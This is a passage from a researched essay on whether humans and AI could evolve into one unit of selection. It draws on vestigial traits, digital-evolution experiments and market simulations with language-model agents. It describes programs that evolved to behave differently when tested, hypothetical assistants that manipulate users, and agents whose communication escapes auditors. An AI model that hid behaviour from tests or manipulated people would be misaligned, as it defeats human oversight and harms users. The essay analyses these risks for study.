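The second holds only to a small extent. Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with their apps, and that children often share their parents' subscriptions. But a child can install a different assistant the next day, and a provider can replace the underlying model for all its users at once. Rainey says that humans and their gut microbes would be selected together if babies got all their microbes from their mothers and never picked up others. People, however, keep getting AI assistants from sources other than their parents.

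Human-AI composites differ, since assistants store different memories and preferences. But many people use the same few models, and nobody has shown that differences between assistants both affect how many children their users have and get passed on to those children. Researchers could look for early signs of inheritance by checking whether adults' AI systems resemble their parents' systems more than they resemble those of unrelated people of similar age and income.

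Even if a government passed Rainey's law tomorrow, selection would be slow. A new type of composite that left 10% more children than the rest would need about 48 generations to grow from 1% of the population to half, which is some 1,200 years at 25 years a generation. Rainey expects people to become dependent much sooner, because AI, unlike a hammer, learns from its user and responds immediately. That is plausible, but this dependence would come from learning and habit, and it can develop without any transition in individuality.

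Joint reproduction would make AI's survival depend on human survival. If an assistant could be copied only when its user had a child, an assistant that killed or sterilised its users would die out. But the AI's success would depend on the number of children, not on anyone's happiness or freedom. An assistant that manipulated each generation of users into having 10% more children would have 2.6 times as many copies after ten generations as one that let users decide for themselves.

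If a child could inherit AI from either parent, the mother's and father's AIs would compete to be passed on, and a version that was good at winning could spread even if it harmed the family. Rainey notes that inheriting mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy, from only one parent prevents a similar conflict, and suggests that inheriting AI from one parent would work best. He also worries that states or religious groups would interfere with what parents pass on. A company that can update every device overnight could already do this more easily.

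### AI systems that never reproduce, and businesses that might

Rainey and Hochberg argue in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) that growing interdependence could eventually turn humans and AI into one unit of selection. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), a statement on their side from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes a possible future in which humans provide reproduction and energy while AI acts as the informational hub. It lists as early signs AI's influence on whom people marry and whether they get jobs, and people's reliance on AI for memory and decisions. These are signs of interdependence, but cities and electricity grids have also made people interdependent without making them parts of an organism.

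Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is clearer about what is missing. An "autogenic" transition is one in which a lineage produces a new component itself and then incorporates it into its own reproduction, instead of merging with an outsider. He considers three routes:

- AI systems that persist and improve without reproducing could change which humans have children. Today's language models fit this description fairly well, but on this route no human–AI composite reproduces, so it stops short of a transition.
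- AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with humans, as separate species do. The partners' interests might diverge, so each would need ways of punishing or leaving the other.
- Children could inherit AI from their parents, as in the 2023 proposal. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate.

He calls the analysis speculative. He is right that people could overlook such a transition because its new component would look like a tool, but many tools remain tools. He says himself that language and dams have changed the course of evolution without becoming parts of a new individual.

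The paper's suggestion about businesses would require fewer changes to human life. Firms vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a portable AI system contained a firm's routines, knowledge, training and decision-making, somebody could copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit new staff and form a descendant firm that resembles its parent. Competition could then favour the firms that produce the most descendants, and Rainey expects these firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they comply with the AI's routines.

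Franchises already work somewhat like this, with manuals in place of AI. An AI system could copy more of the business, including judgements that nobody wrote down, so that new firms resemble their parents more closely. This would answer part of Nejad Kourki's objection, because firms would reproduce as well as grow. Researchers could test the idea by identifying new firms that start with a copy of another firm's agents and checking whether they resemble that parent more than they resemble other firms in the same industry.

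However, the humans would not be parts of the new unit as cells are parts of a body. A descendant firm inherits its AI but has to hire its people, who raise children without the firm's involvement. Its staff are more like a resource it draws from its surroundings. They could lose control over their work without any major transition, and a firm that values them only for their compliance has little reason to keep them once a compliant machine costs less.

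### What becoming a part would mean

More than a billion years ago, two microbes formed a partnership that became the complex cell. One gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which kept an essential function but lost its independence and most of its genes. Rainey warns in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that humans could end up in a similar position even though they invented AI, because nothing in evolutionary theory guarantees control to the lineage that starts a transition.

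Mitochondria have been extremely successful in biological terms, because they multiply wherever complex cells do. People in their position might be numerous, well supplied and indispensable, but they would have lost control over institutions and over their own reproduction. Hochberg, in the institute's statement, calls such a transformation "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because earlier losses of autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. But an organisation can be stable while its members live badly. As far as anyone knows, a mitochondrion has no interests that losing its independence could harm, whereas a person who needs permission to choose a job or have a child has lost something important.

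A composite of humans and AI need not have a single mind. In *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, Shi (2026) replies to Rainey and Hochberg that something could have properties of an evolutionary individual without being a cognitive individual, because being a cognitive individual would require additional organisation. A honeybee colony, for example, reproduces as a unit, though each bee has its own brain. People could likewise continue to think for themselves and object to things within a system that no longer responded to them.

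Humans might not become as fully integrated into a larger unit as the mitochondrion did. Nejad Kourki reports several doubts raised by the biologist Daniel McShea about transitions in human societies. One is that the parts of a new individual usually become simpler, but there is little evidence of this in humans. Another is that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and reversible. Unlike a mitochondrion, which can't recover its lost genes, an accountant can learn to farm. Nejad Kourki also questions whether complexity must reduce the freedom of the parts, citing work by David Graeber and David Wengrow on early cities that developed sophisticated social systems without strong central control.

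These doubts apply to human societies so far, but a society where AI made most decisions might be different. People can relearn a skill only while somebody or something can still teach it, and they can leave a system only if they have another way to live. One could therefore watch whether individuals and communities can still feed themselves, raise children and settle disputes when their AI systems fail.

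The comparison with mitochondria may be too optimistic about whether humans would remain part of a composite with AI. Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy. If humans supplied the composite with reproduction and energy, as Rainey and Hochberg imagine, they would keep their place only while nothing else could provide these more efficiently. AI systems don't need human births to make copies of themselves, and they already get their electricity from power stations. People still build and run those power stations, but machines may eventually do that work.

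## What vestigial traits can and cannot show about the future of humans

Cells still need their mitochondria, but a part that an organism no longer needs may shrink into a vestigial trait, which has lost most or all of the function it evolved for. Human participation in firms and states might shrink in a similar way once AI can replace it.

In a footnote to an 1863 letter, reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*, Samuel Butler gave the small knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as an example of a vestige in machines. Early pipes had a broad, flat base there so that a smoker could rest the hot bowl on a table without marking it, and later pipes kept only a stub. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection acts more promptly than natural selection. He used the idea again in *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel that grew out of the letter. In its chapters called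 "The Book of the Machines", a scholar cites useless rudimentary organs as evidence that machines descend from earlier machines.

In Butler's examples, the useless part belongs to a machine. The argument about AI instead has to treat a firm, a state or an economy as the organism, and human participation in it, such as the work of a firm's clerks, as the trait. In this analogy, AI removes the need that maintained the trait, as darkness removes a fish's need for eyes.

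Whether a human trait counts as vestigial depends on what we treat as the organism. In a second essay, published in 1865, Butler treated machines as extra limbs of the human body. On that view, a person who hands work to an AI has gained a limb, and nothing about the person has become vestigial. This fits people who own or control the AI they use, but not a clerk whose employer buys an AI. Butler remarked that the rich have far more of these limbs than the poor.

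Another, looser comparison treats the person as the organism and intelligence as the trait. The Humanist's *Are We Moving Backwards?* warns that people's mental powers may fade as they leave their thinking to AI, and cites Darwin's view that organs can shrink through disuse. People do lose skills they stop practising, but their children don't inherit the loss. A firm could also stop employing people even if their mental powers had not faded.

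### How cavefish lost their eyes

*Relaxed selection in the wild* (Lahti et al., 2009) defines relaxed selection as the weakening or removal of a source of selection that had been important in maintaining a trait. The trait can then decline in three ways. If it reduces survival or reproduction, selection favours individuals with less of it. If it affects neither, mutations that damage it can build up because selection no longer removes them. Selection for another trait can also reduce it when the same genes influence both.

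Biologists have studied all of these in the Mexican tetra, a small river fish. Water swept some tetras into dark caves, where their descendants lost their eyes and much of their colour. The cave and river forms can still interbreed, so researchers can cross them to test explanations for these losses.

*The energetic cost of vision and the evolution of eyeless Mexican cavefish* (Moran, Softley and Warrant, 2015) calculates that, in tetras with eyes, vision takes 15% of the resting metabolism of a 1-gram fish and 5% of that of an 8.5-gram fish, whose eyes and brain are smaller relative to its body. In a cave with little food, a young fish would gain a lot by doing without vision.

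The saving probably comes from not maintaining eyes, because cavefish embryos still start to build them. According to Knowable Magazine's *How the cavefish lost its eyes*, cells in the lens begin to die after about a day, and the retina, the light-sensing tissue at the back of the eye, dies after about five. In an experiment published in 2000, researchers swapped lenses between cavefish and river fish embryos. The cavefish's eye then grew a retina, while the river fish's eye stayed small. So the blind cavefish had kept much of what it takes to make an eye.

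Evidence also suggests that harmless mutations accumulated. The Society for Molecular Biology and Evolution reports a study of mutations that cut a gene's instructions short and probably disable it. In some cave populations, as many as 30% of these mutations had become common, compared with less than 2% in any river population. The affected genes also showed other signs of relaxed selection.

The best evidence for side effects concerns colour. *Natural selection versus neutral mutation in the evolution of subterranean life* (Culver, Kowalko and Pipan, 2023) reviews experiments in which disabling a gene called *oca2* made river fish albino and also made them sleep less. Sleeping less might give a cavefish more time to feed, although nobody has shown that it does. The evidence for eyes is weaker. Genes for small eyes lie close to genes that draw fish towards vibrations, which helps them find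 prey in the dark, but these could be separate genes rather than the same ones. When Espinasa, Bibliowicz and colleagues (2014) crossed cave and river fish in *Enhanced prey capture skills in Astyanax cavefish larvae*, young fish with smaller eyes were no better at catching prey in the dark.

Most specialists now think that losing the eyes brought some advantage, according to a physiologist quoted in Knowable Magazine. Culver and colleagues think that selection and harmless mutation both contributed, and complain that most studies show only that one of them could have caused the loss.

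The explanation may also differ between species. *Eigenmannia*, a South American cavefish, lost its eyes but kept an electric organ, and producing electric fields can take up to a quarter of a fish's energy. *Spooky Interaction at a Distance in Cave and Surface Dwelling Electric Fishes* infers that the fish has enough food in its cave and that the need to save energy probably did not drive the loss of its eyes. This is suggestive, but even a fish with enough food to power an electric organ might benefit from saving the energy used by eyes it doesn't need.

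### Why cost matters for speed

Lahti expects every trait without a function to disappear eventually, but this can take a very long time. According to Lahti and colleagues, removing a source of selection makes a trait more likely to be lost, but the effect on any particular trait is often unclear. It depends partly on how much keeping the trait reduces the organism's fitness.

Standard approximations in population genetics show how large this difference can be. Take a population of *N* = 10,000 fish, each with two copies of every gene. A mutation that damages the eye starts as one copy among 20,000. Suppose each copy raises its bearer's fitness by *s* = 0.01 because it saves energy. If the mutation spreads to the whole population, it takes roughly 2 ln(2*N*)/*s* generations, or about 2,000. A mutation with no effect on fitness can spread only by chance, and if it reaches the whole population,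 it takes about 4*N* generations, or 40,000.

Most new mutations die out instead. The chance of taking over is about 2*s* for the mutation that saves energy and 1/(2*N*) for the neutral one. Culver and colleagues cite a rate of about one damaging mutation per 100,000 gene copies in each generation. With that rate, the figures are:

| | Saves energy | No effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a new mutation takes over | 2% | 0.005% |
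| Average wait for one that will | 250 generations | 100,000 generations |
| Time it then takes to spread | 2,000 generations | 40,000 generations |

Altogether, the neutral loss takes about 60 times as long. These figures are for a single gene, but an eye depends on many genes, and any of them can break, so some damage would come sooner.

Population size matters too. Some estimates for one Mexican cave are closer to 200 fish than to 10,000. A neutral mutation can spread through 200 fish in about 800 generations, but the average wait for it is still 100,000 generations, compared with 12,500 for the mutation that saves energy. The most thorough estimate that Culver and colleagues cite is that cave and river fish separated between 161,000 and 191,000 generations ago, which leaves time for both mutations to appear and spread.

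River fish that stray into the caves slow the evolution of blindness by bringing back working genes. In one model, selection for blindness prevails only if its strength, *s*, is more than 48 times the rate of immigration. With *s* = 0.01, that means less than about one immigrant for every 4,800 fish in each generation.

### From fish to firms

If AI makes two human roles equally unnecessary, an organisation should drop the more expensive one first. The number of generations a trait takes to disappear can't be used to predict how many years a role will last. Butler remarked that human selection acts promptly, and a firm doesn't have to wait for a lucky mutation. A manager can abolish a job in an afternoon, and rivals can copy the decision.

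A role can also have drawbacks beyond its salary. Someone who has to approve every trade may earn little and still cost a bank a fortune in delays. Elections cost a state little money, but rulers can lose their jobs in them. Rulers who no longer needed voters might therefore try to get rid of elections while keeping a much more expensive royal household. Even an expensive role can last if it earns more than it costs, just as *Eigenmannia* keeps its electric organ despite the energy it uses.

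Researchers could check whether firms drop the costlier roles first among those that AI performs equally well. But ordinary economics also predicts this, so finding it would not show that the comparison with vestigial traits adds anything.

The comparison is more useful for losses that nobody intends. Suppose a company lets its AI agents exchange data in a compressed format because it is faster. Its auditors can no longer follow what the agents do, even though the company wasn't trying to remove them or save on their salaries. Neglect can have a similar effect. If a human backup team costs almost nothing, a company may keep it for years but stop training it, then discover during a breakdown that nobody on the team remembers what to do.

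One loss can also cause another. Many fish use sight to adjust their colour to their surroundings. *A pleiotropic interaction between vision loss and hypermelanism in Astyanax mexicanus* proposes that early cavefish therefore became darker as they went blind, and that selection then removed the extra pigment because it wasted energy. Similarly, a law firm that replaced its junior lawyers with AI would later have fewer experienced lawyers to check the AI's work. It might then stop checking, even if it had never planned to.

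### Vestiges that remain

A trait can long outlast its function. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) describes California ground squirrels that have lived without predatory snakes for 70,000 to 300,000 years. The squirrels have lost some of their resistance to venom, but they still respond to snakes defensively and approach snake-like sticks with caution. Biologists have repeatedly observed that behaviour lasts longer than anatomy, although nobody has compared the two systematically. One likely reason is that a behaviour burdens an animal only when the animal performs it, whereas an organ has to be grown and constantly maintained.

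Some of the cases are less comforting for humans. Certain Hawaiian crickets attract parasites when they sing. Many males have lost the wing structures that produce the sound but still make the singing movements. According to Rayner and colleagues, losing one component of a trait can protect the rest, because the remainder no longer does enough harm for selection to remove it.

Human oversight could persist after losing its original function, as vestigial traits do. Suppose a bank requires an employee to approve each loan. At first the employee reads the files and rejects some, which takes time and loses business. If the bank cuts the time allowed to three seconds, approval costs almost nothing, and the bank has little reason to abolish it. Every loan would still have a human approval, although the employee no longer decides anything. To find out whether people still have influence, one would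 have to check how often their objections change the result.

Parts of a lost trait can also survive because they are useful elsewhere. *Molecular evolution of anthocyanin pigmentation genes following losses of flower color* found that plants whose flowers had lost their pigment still had the core genes for making it. Selection on two of these genes had weakened but not disappeared, presumably because the plants used them for something else. Human skills might likewise outlast the jobs that required them if people keep using those skills at home, in clubs or in other jobs. People could then return to the old jobs more easily than if they had to learn the skills from scratch.

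Some vestigial traits later become useful. Threespine sticklebacks that colonised freshwater lakes faced fewer predators, but kept some of their defensive behaviour for up to 20,000 years. When trout later arrived, the sticklebacks quickly developed stronger responses, and the old behaviour may have helped them do so. Similarly, a human role that seems pointless in ordinary times could prove useful in a crisis, if it has not been abolished by then.

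It's also easy to be wrong about what is useless. In 1893 the anatomist Robert Wiedersheim listed 86 human organs as vestiges. Researchers later found functions for some of them, according to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works. A firm that removes people because they seem to contribute nothing can make the same mistake, and it may not notice if those people were preventing a rare problem.

### What must be a unit of selection

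The tetras lost their eyes in the dark because the fish reproduced and their offspring inherited their traits. Firms and states rarely reproduce, and the world economy has no rivals, so selection between economies cannot remove humans from it.

The comparison therefore has to apply to business practices. An automated way of handling invoices, for example, can spread through an industry while the manual way disappears. But then human work is one of the competing practices rather than part of a larger organism. "Human participation will become vestigial" would mean only that practices involving people spread more slowly than practices without them. This may be true of handling invoices but not of nursing, so the claim needs evidence for each kind of work.

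Biological language can also hide who makes the decisions. Nugen (2025), in *Darwin in the machine*, questions evolutionary narratives that portray AI systems as separate, autonomous individuals. Evolutionary descriptions of firms call for the same caution. When a company replaces its call centre with AI, particular people approve the plan, and others may profit from it, whereas a fish species loses its eyes without anyone deciding that it should. One can ask the people involved for their reasons, and courts or shareholders can sometimes stop them.

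### What people can do that eyes cannot

Unlike a cavefish's eyes, people can act on the organisations they belong to. They can own shares in a firm that no longer employs them and collect its profits. They can vote for a law that requires a human judge, or a tax that makes replacing people more expensive. They can also strike, sabotage machines or refuse to buy from a company. People can change the conditions that determine which firms and AI systems succeed, whereas cavefish cannot bring light into their cave.

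History offers some support. The Ethics Centre, an Australian organisation, says industry often treated people as little more than cogs. Workers formed unions, more people gained the vote, and governments passed laws on working hours and safety.

Unlike an eye, which cannot survive outside the fish, people can also survive outside the organisation. An employee who loses a job may find another, retire or live on savings. Even if every firm stopped employing people, that would not by itself kill anyone. The comparison with vestigial traits is therefore relevant to the loss of economic roles and of control over institutions, but gives no direct reason to expect human extinction.

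Finally, people have worth apart from their function. Unlike an eye, an unemployed person has a life that can go well or badly. Calling a trait vestigial is a claim about what maintains it, and implies nothing about what anyone deserves. Parents don't value a baby for its output, and society has no reason to value people less because a firm no longer needs them.

### Whether these powers depend on being needed

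A pessimist can reply that people's ability to resist is also a trait that their usefulness maintained. Strikers have influence because production stops without them. The gains the Ethics Centre describes came in economies that relied on people for most of their labour. Governments may have listened to citizens partly because they needed their taxes and military service. If AI removes these needs, it may also remove the reasons the powerful had for sharing power.

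This reply is strongest against strikes, because a strike has no effect if nobody needs the strikers' work. It is weaker against ownership, at least for people who own something. A shareholder does not have to work, but shares have value only while courts and police enforce the owner's rights. Votes fall somewhere in between. Pensioners can vote although they no longer work, but they live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and no democracy has yet had to govern a population whose work it did not need.

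Saying that people have worth apart from their function doesn't answer the reply either. That worth gives them a claim to good treatment, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will honour the claim. Humans have often recognised that animals can suffer and treated them badly anyway.

But the reply also goes too far if it means that the loss of power is automatic. A right that loses its original support is like a trait under relaxed selection. It may last a long time if it hardly burdens the powerful, but disappear quickly if it burdens them heavily. By this reasoning, a universal right to a small income might be safer than a right to veto what AI systems do, although the veto would protect people's influence much better.

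People also hold these powers now, while firms and governments still need humans. People could use these powers to spread ownership of AI more widely, or to require human consent before anyone copies certain systems. Such rules would protect people later only if those who could enforce them still had a reason to do so.

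## Experiments in which computer programs evolve

Rules about who may copy AI systems matter mainly because of what selection might produce without them. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied such selection on a small scale by letting short programs copy themselves inside a computer, without choosing which ones survive.

### Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes a simulated computer called Tierra, whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program has its own block of memory. Other programs can read and run the code in that block but can't write to it. The programs take turns using the processor. When the memory is about 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs, beginning with those that are old or make many errors. Instructions also occasionally change at random, especially during copying.

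Ray wrote only the first program, called the ancestor, which is 80 instructions long. It finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a block of memory that size and copies itself there one instruction at a time. After the computer had run about 400,000 instructions, a single ancestor had multiplied into about 375 programs, which filled the memory.

A single changed bit can turn a descendant into a parasite. The ancestor finds its parts by looking for short markers, and the marker for its copying code differs by one bit from the marker for its end. If an error turns the first into the second, the program measures itself as 45 instructions long and passes on only those 45, so its offspring have no copying code. When the offspring look for the missing marker, they also search nearby memory, and if a complete program is there, they use its code to copy themselves. Parasites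 typically appeared within the first few million instructions. If they became too common, many could not find a host, so the reaper deleted them and the hosts recovered.

Other ways of living followed:

| Program | Instructions | How it reproduces |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Uses its own copying code |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying code |
| Resistant host | 79 | Uses its own code, and the first parasite dies out around it |
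| Later parasite | 51 | Can live off the resistant host |
| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Uses its own code and makes parasites copy it too |
| Social program | 61 | Can reproduce only beside similar programs |
| Cheater | 27 | Exploits social programs by slipping in between them |

When a parasite runs a hyper-parasite's copying code, the hyper-parasite keeps control and replaces the parasite's record of its own location and length with the hyper-parasite's. The parasite then uses its processor time to copy the hyper-parasite, which drove the parasites to extinction. Resistance was also hard to overcome, since of 15 variants with 51 instructions that Ray tested against a resistant host, only one could persist alongside it.

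Ray did not design these strategies, but he set the conditions that made them possible. This kind of parasite could not have arisen if programs had been unable to run each other's code. He also decided how processor time depended on a program's length. Short programs had an advantage when every program got equal turns, but in one run where the rules favoured long programs, they grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Whoever sets the rules for using memory and processors therefore has a lot of influence over what evolves, even when nobody sets a goal. Companies that rent out computing power to AI agents would have the same kind of influence.

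Two populations in Tierra died out after their programs had grown to between 700 and 1,400 instructions while the error rate stayed the same. The rate was one error per 1,000 to 2,500 copied instructions, so the 80-instruction ancestor made at most 0.08 errors per copy on average, but a program of 1,000 instructions made between 0.4 and 1. The last programs produced only sterile offspring.

### Avida and the hidden fast replicators

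Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993. Its programs still copy themselves, but researchers can reward those that perform calculations, such as adding two numbers, with extra processor time (Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues, *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, 2013). *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls Avida an instance of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it, because its programs meet Lewontin's conditions.

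Avida also has parasites, which steal processor time from their hosts. A parasite can infect a host only if the two have at least one calculation in common, so hosts can escape by changing what they calculate, and parasites can then change in response. Researchers built this method of infection into the system, so Tierra is better evidence that parasitism can arise without anyone planning it.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an Avida experiment with a test meant to remove programs that replicated fast. Programs survived by replicating slowly in the test environment and fast outside it.

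To see why such programs spread, suppose a filter deletes every program that doubles in number more than once an hour during a test. One variant always doubles hourly, while another doubles hourly during the test but every half hour outside it. Both pass, but after ten hours of unrestricted growth outside the test, one copy of the first becomes 1,024 copies and one copy of the second becomes about a million. Without the filter, the second variant would have no advantage over programs that always double every half hour, but the filter deletes those programs.

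A program can do this without understanding that it is being tested, as long as its behaviour depends on something that differs between the test and normal conditions. The case also complicates the distinction between breeding and blind selection, because the researcher chose what to remove and selection still produced the opposite of what they wanted.

Lehman and colleagues were looking for surprises when they chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions by researchers in the field. The collection is good evidence that programs can evolve to evade tests, but it can't show how often they do.

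### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida start with a program that can already copy itself. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random code instead. Its "soup" held 131,072 programs of 64 random bytes each, written in a language with only ten instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in pairs, ran the combined code and split the result back into two programs. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, but no outside process scored or copied the programs.

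Self-replicating programs took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Takeovers were about as common when the researchers turned off random mutation. But in 1,000 runs of 128 rounds each, replicators took over just three times, so they had rarely been there from the start. Even when the researchers added a working replicator they had written themselves, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time.

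Whether replicators arose depended heavily on the programming language. In a version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself into the neighbouring program, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 rounds. A random soup of the size used would contain about 512 programs beginning with any given byte. In a language called SUBLEQ, the shortest replicator the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and no replicators appeared even after billions of executions. A variant of SUBLEQ allowed a 25-byte replicator, but none arose there either. The chance of randomly generating one particular 25-byte sequence is about 1 in 10^60, although other sequences might also work.

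The 2024 study concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes two of the original researchers, casts doubt on this. The team built a detector that can recognise a replicator before it spreads. When programs interacted, the detector checked about 5 million programs on average before it found the first replicator. When the researchers generated completely random programs instead, it had to check about 29 million. But when they made half of the random bytes valid instructions, it had to check only 450,000.

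Random search was therefore faster once people had adjusted it to the language. But isolated random programs can't take over a soup, because a replicator needs access to other programs' memory to spread. An AI agent that can copy itself would similarly need computers for its descendants to run on.

### When people set a test but don't control copying

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) added mathematics problems to a soup of 524,288 random programs, divided among 32 areas that each had their own formula to calculate. The programs were 32 bytes long and used the instructions of the Z80, a real microprocessor. A program that gave correct answers for three inputs had a 100% chance of interacting with its chosen partner, minus a penalty for slow calculation. A program that failed had a 30% chance. Solving the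 problem therefore gave a program more opportunities to copy itself, but the code for copying still had to evolve.

The researchers ran most versions of the experiment 100 times, for a million rounds each. Replication and problem-solving consistently evolved together, but not at the same pace. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, which left no room for solving mathematical problems. As they spread, the number of solved problems fell. Later, replicators with a much more compact copying method took over, and their descendants used the free space to solve problems. Compact replicators also took over when there were no problems to solve, but more slowly.

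The early decline shows the limits of rewards that don't control copying. A program that solved its problem but couldn't replicate interacted more often, which only gave it more chances to be overwritten. A replicator that failed the test could still spread with less than a third of the opportunities. If AI agents could copy themselves, rewarding the helpful ones more might not stop unhelpful ones from spreading, at least for a time.

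In a minority of runs, programs also evolved to behave differently during the test. This was more common when the deduction for slow calculation was larger. The test placed the input number in a storage location in the processor that held zero whenever programs interacted. Some programs stopped early only when the number there was not zero, which reduced the deduction without interrupting their copying. They still gave the right answers, so this wasn't cheating, but a similar difference in behaviour allowed the fast replicators in Avida to pass their test.

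Letting programs do their own copying didn't make them better at mathematics. The programs solved more of the harder problems when the researchers had the system copy them exactly, partly because they no longer needed any of their 32 bytes for copying. If this holds for larger systems, developers who want capable AI have little reason to let it reproduce by itself, though people who want AI that is hard to shut down would still have a reason to do so.

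### When people's software does the copying

The Darwin Gödel Machine is closer to how companies develop AI. Its coding agents rewrite their own code and tools, but not the language model behind them. In each step, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and the parent produces a modified version of itself. The system then scores that version on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and Polyglot, a set of coding exercises. These scores largely determine which agents become parents.

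*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) reports that the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. In one comparison on SWE-bench, the same agent wrote every new version, and improvement did not continue. In another, the researchers removed the archive of older agents and always modified the newest one, and there was very little progress. Keeping older agents gives the search other places to start from if the newest version proves hard to improve.

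The agents can alter themselves, but the researchers' software decides which of them get to do so and keeps the results. The main differences from the other systems are:

| System | What people set | What makes the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Memory, processor time and deletion | The programs |
| Avida | The same, plus rewards for calculations | The programs |
| 2024 soup | The language and how programs meet | Programs, once replication arises |
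| 2026 soup | The same, plus tests that affect how often programs interact | Programs, once replication arises |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Coding tests and how to choose parents | The researchers' software |

Later systems keep this arrangement but change how they select agents. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which selects an agent partly by how productive its whole line of descendants is, as Harris's model suggests it should. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (August 2026) continued this work on self-improving coding agents.

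The Darwin Gödel Machine could still select a parent agent that scores well without being better at programming. But that agent can't spread by running its neighbour's copying code, as a Tierra parasite does, unless it breaks out of the system that runs it. The researchers can also stop making new versions at any time.

### From small programs to AI

These experiments support part of the argument that natural selection makes AI selfish. Where programs are easy to copy and can reach each other's resources, exploitation can arise quickly without any intelligence. Very simple programs can also evolve hidden differences between how they behave in a test and how they behave elsewhere. Waiting to check for such differences until AI is clever enough to plan a deception would therefore be a mistake.

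But copying in these worlds is far easier than it would be for an AI agent on the internet. Tierra's ancestor needs 813 instructions for each copy after its first, and Ray's laptop ran 12 million instructions an hour, enough for almost 15,000 copies. A large language model needs expensive hardware, usually owned by someone else, who may notice the bill. An agent that calls a model over the internet has much less to copy, but it stops working if the company running the model cuts off its access.

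Ray also noted that his results might not carry over to ordinary software because almost any random change to real machine code breaks it, whereas he designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes better. This fragility is less of an obstacle for AI agents, because a language model can write a deliberate change and test whether the new version works, as the Darwin Gödel Machine already does. Useful variation may therefore now be easier to obtain than independent copying.

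The experiments also leave out people. Tierra, for example, has no one who could lose a job to a program, pay for its processor time or try to shut it down. The results therefore can't be used to estimate how likely people are to lose control of AI, or what would happen to them if they did. They show what blind selection can produce once it is under way, but not how close today's AI is to evolving that way.

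Ray ran these small programs on a simulated computer partly because programs that evolved in real machine code might turn into viruses that would be hard to eradicate. To the real computer, the simulated programs were only data and could do no more harm than a text file. AI agents that do useful work can't be isolated so completely, since they need access to real files, websites and other software.

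## Experiments with language-model agents under competition

In most experiments with language-model agents, people or their software still copy the agents. Researchers make agents compete for customers, votes or resources, and either train a model on whatever won or pass the winners' instructions to new agents. Passing on instructions creates lineages that selection can act on. Training usually changes a single model, so it shows what a competitive goal can do to an AI system but not which systems would spread.

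### Selection in a simulated market

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to natural selection. Each market had 20 agents, which all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their prompts. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency. In every round, it had to multiply and subtract five-digit numbers, and it earned 100 units for any answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other had no fine for mistakes but charged agents one unit for every token (a fragment of text) they wrote.

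When an agent went bankrupt, a new one took its place, with a prompt that Claude had rewritten from the prompt of one of the five most profitable agents. In a third version, the researchers replaced two agents at random in each round, whatever their results. They ran each version ten times, for 25 rounds:

| | Correct answers, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round |
|---|---|---|
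| Fines for wrong answers | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market, although nothing there rewarded wrong answers. The market charged agents for tokens, and agents that wrote more tended to be right more often, so the accurate ones went bankrupt first. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round and is bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that writes 160 lasts until the seventeenth. Cavefish may have lost their colour in a similar way, as a side effect of selection for another trait.

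The agents didn't know about the fines or charges, received no feedback and had no memory, so none of them could have planned to cut corners. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent left at the end descended from a single founder.

Accuracy also seemed to rise under random replacement, although with only ten runs this could be chance. Claude may tend to make prompts more thorough when it rewrites them, which would explain part of the rise to 94% in the first market. But the fall to 10% went against any such tendency, so it is good evidence of selection.

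The second market is unrealistic in an important way, because its customers pay as much for a wrong answer as for a right one. Few people would do that for arithmetic, which is easy to check. People might do it for a summary of a long contract, because checking the summary would mean reading the contract. The experiment was also short. About 50 agents went bankrupt in each run with token charges, or two and a half times the population. That was enough for accuracy to collapse, but perhaps not for agents that were both brief and accurate to evolve.

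### Training models to win over an audience

Evidence that competition can make models less truthful comes mainly from training experiments. In the best-known study, *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the versions and chose between them. El and Zou trained the writer on the version that most of this audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

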